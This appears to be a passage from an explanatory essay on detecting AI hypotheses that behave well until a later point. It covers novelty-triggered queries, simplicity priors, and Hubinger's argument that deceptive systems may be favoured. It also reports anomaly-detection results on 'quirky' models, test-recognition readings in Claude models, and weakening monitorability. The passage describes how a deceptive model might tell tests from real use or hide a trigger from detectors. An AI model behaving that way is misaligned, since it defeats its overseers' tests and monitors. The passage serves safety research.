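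A learner searching for disagreement can produce strange questions. In the tank example, it might generate meaningless patterns of pixels at medium brightness. A person who saw no tank in them would label them all "no tank", and the learner would have found out something about brightness but nothing about tanks. Arbital mentions the partial remedy of asking only questions drawn from a realistic model of the questions people ask. But a model built from the spring's sales will generate more spring sales, so it would filter out the question about July along with the strange ones.

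The mentor also has to know the answer. The shop's owner probably knows in June when the discount ends. Nobody in 2026 has seen an emerald first examined in 2031, so a mentor who answers "green" is predicting, and the learner is adopting the mentor's assumptions about the future. The clinic's doctors may not know where they will send heart patients after the specialist retires, because that depends on who replaces her.

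A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. If the owner says in June that the discount will continue and then changes the plan, the enumeration algorithm will already have deleted the correct hypothesis. Only the wrong one is left on July 1, so the program won't ask, though it would have if nobody had asked the owner in June. Treating answers about the future as uncertain is safer. If the two hypotheses start with equal weights and the program assumes that such answers are right 90 percent of the time, the correct hypothesis keeps a weight of 10 percent after the owner's mistake, so the program can still compare both in July and ask again.

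Some conditions are impossible to include in a question. In Evan Hubinger's example, a hypothesis behaves correctly until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A search for disagreement would have to find those factors to expose the hypothesis. Models may also recognize a test by other signs.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to make tests indistinguishable from real use in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The designers would train a predictor only in artificial worlds, which a computer generates at random. They know the true probability $q_i$ of every outcome in these worlds, so they can reward a prediction $p$ by the formula

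$$1 - (1-\delta)\max_i \frac{p_i + \epsilon}{q_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Asking for help earns zero. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, giving a probability of 90 percent to an outcome whose true probability is 60 percent earns 0.25. If the true probability is 30 percent, the same prediction earns −0.5, and the predictor would have done better to ask.

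Kosoy assumed that the real world comes from the same distribution as the artificial ones, so the predictor can't tell which kind it is in. If the designers run it in $n$ artificial worlds, each for as long as they intend to use it, and it never fails, its chance of failing in real use is on the order of $1/n$. Hubinger agreed that this could catch random failures but said it could not catch failures that depend on a condition. A useful system would need access to real text, from which it could learn the year and whether anyone had factored RSA-2048. Kosoy answered that training in artificial worlds might be enough to produce a useful system. Hubinger expected later training on real data to outweigh that training. Kosoy also said the reward formula was probably not quite right.

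Asking very few questions about the future can be enough to detect a late-diverging hypothesis before $T$. But as with the ordinary triggers, the correct hypothesis must be among those the learner compares. Someone must also be able to pose the question and answer it.

### Asking when an input looks new

A learner can also ask for help because an input is unlike anything the mentor has labeled, even if every hypothesis gives the same answer. Plaut and colleagues use a trigger of this kind in their algorithm for avoiding catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues generalize it in their later work on irreversible environments. At each step, the general version does the following:

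1. An ordinary learning algorithm, designed for tasks without catastrophes, proposes an action.
2. The learner looks through the inputs for which it has asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and keeps those for which the mentor chose the proposed action. It measures the distance from the present input to the nearest of them.
3. If that distance is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new example.
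4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps, to give the ordinary algorithm labels to learn from.

The algorithm relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action for input $x$, and let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ with action $y$. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the assumption is that

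$$\big|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\big| \leq L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

In other words, the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The distance check therefore limits the added risk from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$, while the ordinary learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes. If $L$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the learner makes 100 mistakes, those mistakes add at most 0.1 to the total risk.

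Unlike a trigger based on disagreement, the distance check can lead to a query when all the hypotheses share an error. In the tank example, it could trigger a query about a bright picture of an American tank even if every hypothesis relied on brightness, provided the picture was far enough from the labeled pictures of Soviet tanks. The full guarantee still requires the mentor's policy to be in a class the learner knows.

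Plaut and colleagues show that the algorithm can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with irreversible effects. They split the learner's shortfall into the part from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and the part from reaching worse states. Local generalization limits both. Over $N$ steps, the total shortfall is at most $N+1$ times the bound on added risk, so if that bound falls toward zero as $N$ grows, the average shortfall per step does too.

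The share of steps on which the learner asks for help falls slowly when inputs have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of requests in $N$ steps grows as $N^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for $n$ features. In a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests with one feature, 100,000 with two, and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe this growth as barely slower than asking at every step when $n$ is large, and suggest that starting with a set of examples could reduce it.

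For late divergence, the outcome depends on whether time is a feature. If it isn't, a sale to a member on July 1 can have exactly the same features as one on June 30. The distance between them is then zero, so the program applies the old discount without requesting help.

If time is a feature, every labeled example eventually becomes too old. Suppose an input counts as new when it comes more than 100 steps after the last labeled example. The learner then asks for help about once every 100 steps for as long as it runs, even if the rule never changes. If the rule changes, the next request is on average about 50 steps away, and until then the learner may keep giving the old answer.

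The first request after the change has a lasting effect. The learner compares a proposed action only with examples in which the mentor chose the same action. When the cashier charges a member full price, that adds no example of the discount. The nearest one is still more than 100 steps old, so the program asks every time it is about to apply the discount. In one version of the algorithm, each random label that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies that hypothesis's weight by about 0.37. If the discount hypothesis and the correct one had equal weights at $T$, five such labels would reduce the odds of the discount hypothesis to below 1 in 100.

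Asking more often doesn't give a useful guarantee if the change is sudden. Suppose an action is perfectly safe at step $T-1$ and certain to cause a catastrophe at step $T$, though only the time has changed. Local generalization then requires $L$ to be at least 1 per step. With a threshold of 100 steps, the limit on the added risk of a single mistake is at least 100, which is useless because a risk can't exceed 1. To keep the limit below 1 percent, the threshold would have to be less than a hundredth of a step, so the learner would ask every time. Measuring time in different units doesn't help, because halving every distance doubles $L$.

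A gradual change is easier to handle. If the old action becomes riskier by 0.1 percentage points per step, asking every ten steps limits the added risk of each mistake to about 1 percentage point.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization might fail for a description that recorded only size, but a better description would treat the two spots as very different. The pricing program would need a description that put June 30 and July 1 far apart, and designing one requires knowing that something changes that night. The learner only needs a reliable way to measure how far an input is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

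Without local generalization, the problem can be impossible. Plaut and colleagues consider the case in which any action other than the mentor's causes a catastrophe, so the learner must never make a mistake. They prove that a learner can't do this without constant help, even for some classes of policies that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Rules with an unknown end date illustrate the difference. If the date could be any of a million days, a learner that saw every label could eliminate at least half of the remaining dates with each mistake. It would make at most 20 mistakes, which is a good result for a shop but too many if the first mistake is fatal.

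A novelty trigger can detect a hypothesis that diverges at $T$ if the input looks new. It may also make the learner ask for help before $T$, but the labels the learner gets then can't separate the hypotheses, which still give the same answers.

### Giving less weight to hypotheses that change

Goodman's own solution to the problem of "grue" relies on how people have used words in the past. They have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses conflict but fit the evidence equally well, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched words.

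A learning algorithm has no such history, so its designers usually give it a preference for simple hypotheses instead. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a hypothesis whose rule changes at a certain step gets less weight because the change takes extra bits to describe. Suppose it takes 10 bits to describe a switch from green to blue and another 20 bits to choose one of about a million possible dates. Each version of "grue" then has about a billionth of the weight of "green", and all million versions together have about a thousandth. The learner therefore starts out almost certain that emeralds will stay green, and gives a negligible probability to a change on any particular date.

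This prior chooses between the rules before the evidence arrives, so it doesn't detect anything, and it chooses correctly only if the rule never changes. In the shop, it wrongly favors the permanent discount. If the end date adds 20 bits to the correct rule's description, that rule starts with about a millionth of the permanent discount's weight, and the spring's sales don't change that ratio. A learner with an $\alpha$ of $10^{-5}$ would leave the correct rule out of its top set. On July 1 it would apply the old discount without asking, whereas a learner that gave the two rules equal weights would have asked.

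What counts as simple also depends on the language of the description. In a language with basic words for "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date. Paul Christiano mentioned the choice of programming language as one way a prior over programs might go wrong. Kosoy thought a good enough match was possible, since any two reasonable universal programming languages give similar priors. The priors agree up to a constant factor, but that factor depends on the length of a program that translates between the languages. A translator of more than 30 bits could outweigh the advantage of "green" over one version of "grue".

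A more serious objection is that a deceptive system may have a simpler description than an honest one. Hubinger made this argument with a toy model in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Two systems use the same method of planning, and each chooses the action that it expects will best serve its own goal. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest description. The planning method adds the same amount to both, so

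$$K(M_{\text{aligned}}) - K(M_{\text{deceptive}}) \approx K(U_{\text{aligned}}) - K(U_{\text{deceptive}}),$$

where $M$ is the whole system and $U$ is its goal. The aligned system behaves well in training because its goal describes everything that people want from it, and such a goal is probably complicated. The deceptive system can have almost any goal, because it behaves well in training in order to pursue that goal later. If the aligned goal took 10,000 bits to describe and the deceptive one took 100, the prior would favor deception by a factor of $2^{9{,}900}$.

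The deceptive system doesn't need extra bits for a date, either. A version of "grue" has to specify when it switches, but a system with a goal can work out the best moment when the time comes. A prior that penalizes explicit dates therefore has no effect on it. (Michael Cohen's argument that the honest program should be shorter, because it doesn't have to decide when to deceive, is the main reply.)

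Kosoy accepted that the toy model explains how a system could go wrong when real use differs from training, but not how one could go wrong in the proposed artificial worlds, where the system can't tell training from real use. Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to prevent a competitive system from telling them apart. Kosoy argued that, if so, the real weakness is the assumption that the worlds the designers generate include the true one, and that Cohen and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

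Christiano saw a further problem with simplicity priors. A treacherous hypothesis can contain an agent that notices the prior is poor, replaces it with a better one and therefore predicts the data more efficiently than the honest hypotheses. Cohen asked whether a second treacherous hypothesis could then improve on the first in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Christiano saw no reason why it should, since the first would already have made the improvement. But different treacherous hypotheses might lead for sequences of a billion, a trillion and a quadrillion observations, and each would lose its lead when it turned. These arguments concern idealized learners. The toy model has no measured description lengths, and neither Hubinger nor Kosoy offered any.

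### Looking at how a network produces its answer

Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, and a detector might find the difference if their internal workings reveal it. Kosoy gave a reason for hope in the same discussion. When a system makes a harmful prediction on purpose, some part of it must contain the information that the prediction is false, and a different algorithm should be able to use it to abstain.

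Hubinger doubted that the information would be easy to extract, because a network's weights might contain only a general instruction to find good strategies for some goal, and the deceptive plan would appear only while the network was running. Kosoy replied that an algorithm powerful enough to produce the plan should also be powerful enough to find one that abstains.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has the more modest aim of noticing when a network's internal activity differs from normal, without understanding the network's reasoning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many versions of it on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question came with one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it came with one of 16 others, such as Bob.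 The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with 24 other names, half of them Alice-like and half Bob-like. One of the simplest detectors records the network's internal activations as a list of numbers $z$ and computes the Mahalanobis distance

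$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \bar{z})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \bar{z})},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average for the normal examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together. With a single number, this is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. Another detector, the local outlier factor, checks whether an example lies in a sparser region than its neighbors do. A third applies the same factor to estimates of how much changes inside the network would affect a simple predictor of its answers.

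Johnston and colleagues report AUROC scores averaged across topics. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-like example as more unusual than a random Alice-like one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Model | All questions | Both rules give the same answer | The rules give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Mistral | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
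| Mahalanobis distance | Llama | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Local outlier factor | Mistral | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Local outlier factor | Llama | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Effects of internal changes | Mistral | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| Effects of internal changes | Llama | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.717 |

The fourth column is the most relevant to late divergence because it covers questions on which the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer. A trigger that compared answers would not have fired on these questions, but the detectors did about as well on them as on the others.

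These detectors would still make many mistakes as triggers. If the scores for normal and unusual inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 that raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal inputs catches only about 20 percent of the unusual ones. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 catches about 9 percent.

Scores also varied widely around these averages, depending on the topic. For Llama, the average over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on sentiment. The model had nevertheless learned to treat the two groups of names differently on both of those topics. For Mistral, the average was 0.91 on populations and 0.49 on sentiment. Trying a different detector often didn't help. For example, the scores for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier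 factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and network layers when both used activations.

Detectors that could also learn from unlabeled test questions, some of which contained Bob-like names, scored higher. The best reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this setting to improving a detector gradually as examples of bad behavior accumulate. At step $T$ there are no earlier examples, so the scores in the table are the better guide.

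Some of these detectors' apparent success may come from reacting to superficial novelty. In an earlier version of the test, all the normal questions had the name Alice and all the unusual ones had the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name. When the test used more names, detection became harder on nearly every task, often much harder. A detector trained on spring sales might likewise react to the July date itself, and so raise an alarm on July 1 whether or not the discount had ended.

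Whether a detector can catch a late-diverging rule depends on when the network's internal activity changes. Consider three networks:

- One learns of some event in May, begins using a different rule and happens to give the same answers until July. A detector could catch it before $T$.
- Another switches to a different rule exactly at $T$. A detector could catch it at $T$, as long as it checks the network before the answer takes effect.
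- A third has learned that the discount is permanent. It computes the July price in the same way as the June price, so its activity never becomes unusual and the detector has nothing to find.

A deceptive network might also check on every input whether it is time to start misbehaving. The detector would then have learned this check as normal, and someone would have to look specifically for that kind of computation to find it.

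Anthropic has looked for one such computation in its Claude models, the recognition of a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavior tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. Readings like these could reveal before $T$ that a model's behavior depends on a condition. But cheema points out that Anthropic reported little about whether the belief made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

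A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which is now a common way for one AI system to supervise another. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make monitoring possible appear to be weakening.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

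Designers can still limit the damage from a wrong hypothesis that no method detects. For instance, they can require the mentor's approval for a list of irreversible actions, even when all the hypotheses agree. In the engine example, the list would include filling the engine with oil, so the program would have to ask on the first morning, even if none of its hypotheses implied that the cheap oil was corrosive. The mentor would still need to know enough to refuse the oil.

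Someone has to decide which actions belong on the list. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that learns this from the order of events. If one state comes before another but never after it, the method infers that there is no way back from the second to the first. That works for a broken engine if the data include broken engines. But whether an action is reversible can change at some step. A shop might accept returns for 30 days, and a company might keep copies of deleted files until it closes an old backup system. A learner whose data all come from before the change would keep treating these actions as reversible.

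Other approaches require more knowledge in advance. Plaut and colleagues cite work in which the agent starts with a known safe policy, observes how bad each unsafe action is and periodically returns to its starting state. A safe starting policy is a strong assumption when the hypotheses may diverge later, because a policy that is safe in June may not be safe in July.

Limits on irreversible actions also have drawbacks, because these actions can lead to lasting benefits as well as lasting harm. A learner that may not take them alone depends on the mentor both to get the benefits and to avoid the harm. If the list of restricted actions is long, the mentor will have to approve many harmless ones and may stop examining them carefully.

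Reversible actions can add up to a loss that nobody can repair, so a limit on each action isn't enough. The accounting program may approve payments of up to \$300 by itself. If a late-diverging hypothesis made it approve a thousand fraudulent payments of that size before anyone checked the accounts, the company would lose \$300,000. With a limit of \$3,000 a day and a review every evening, the company could lose at most \$3,000 before someone had a chance to notice.
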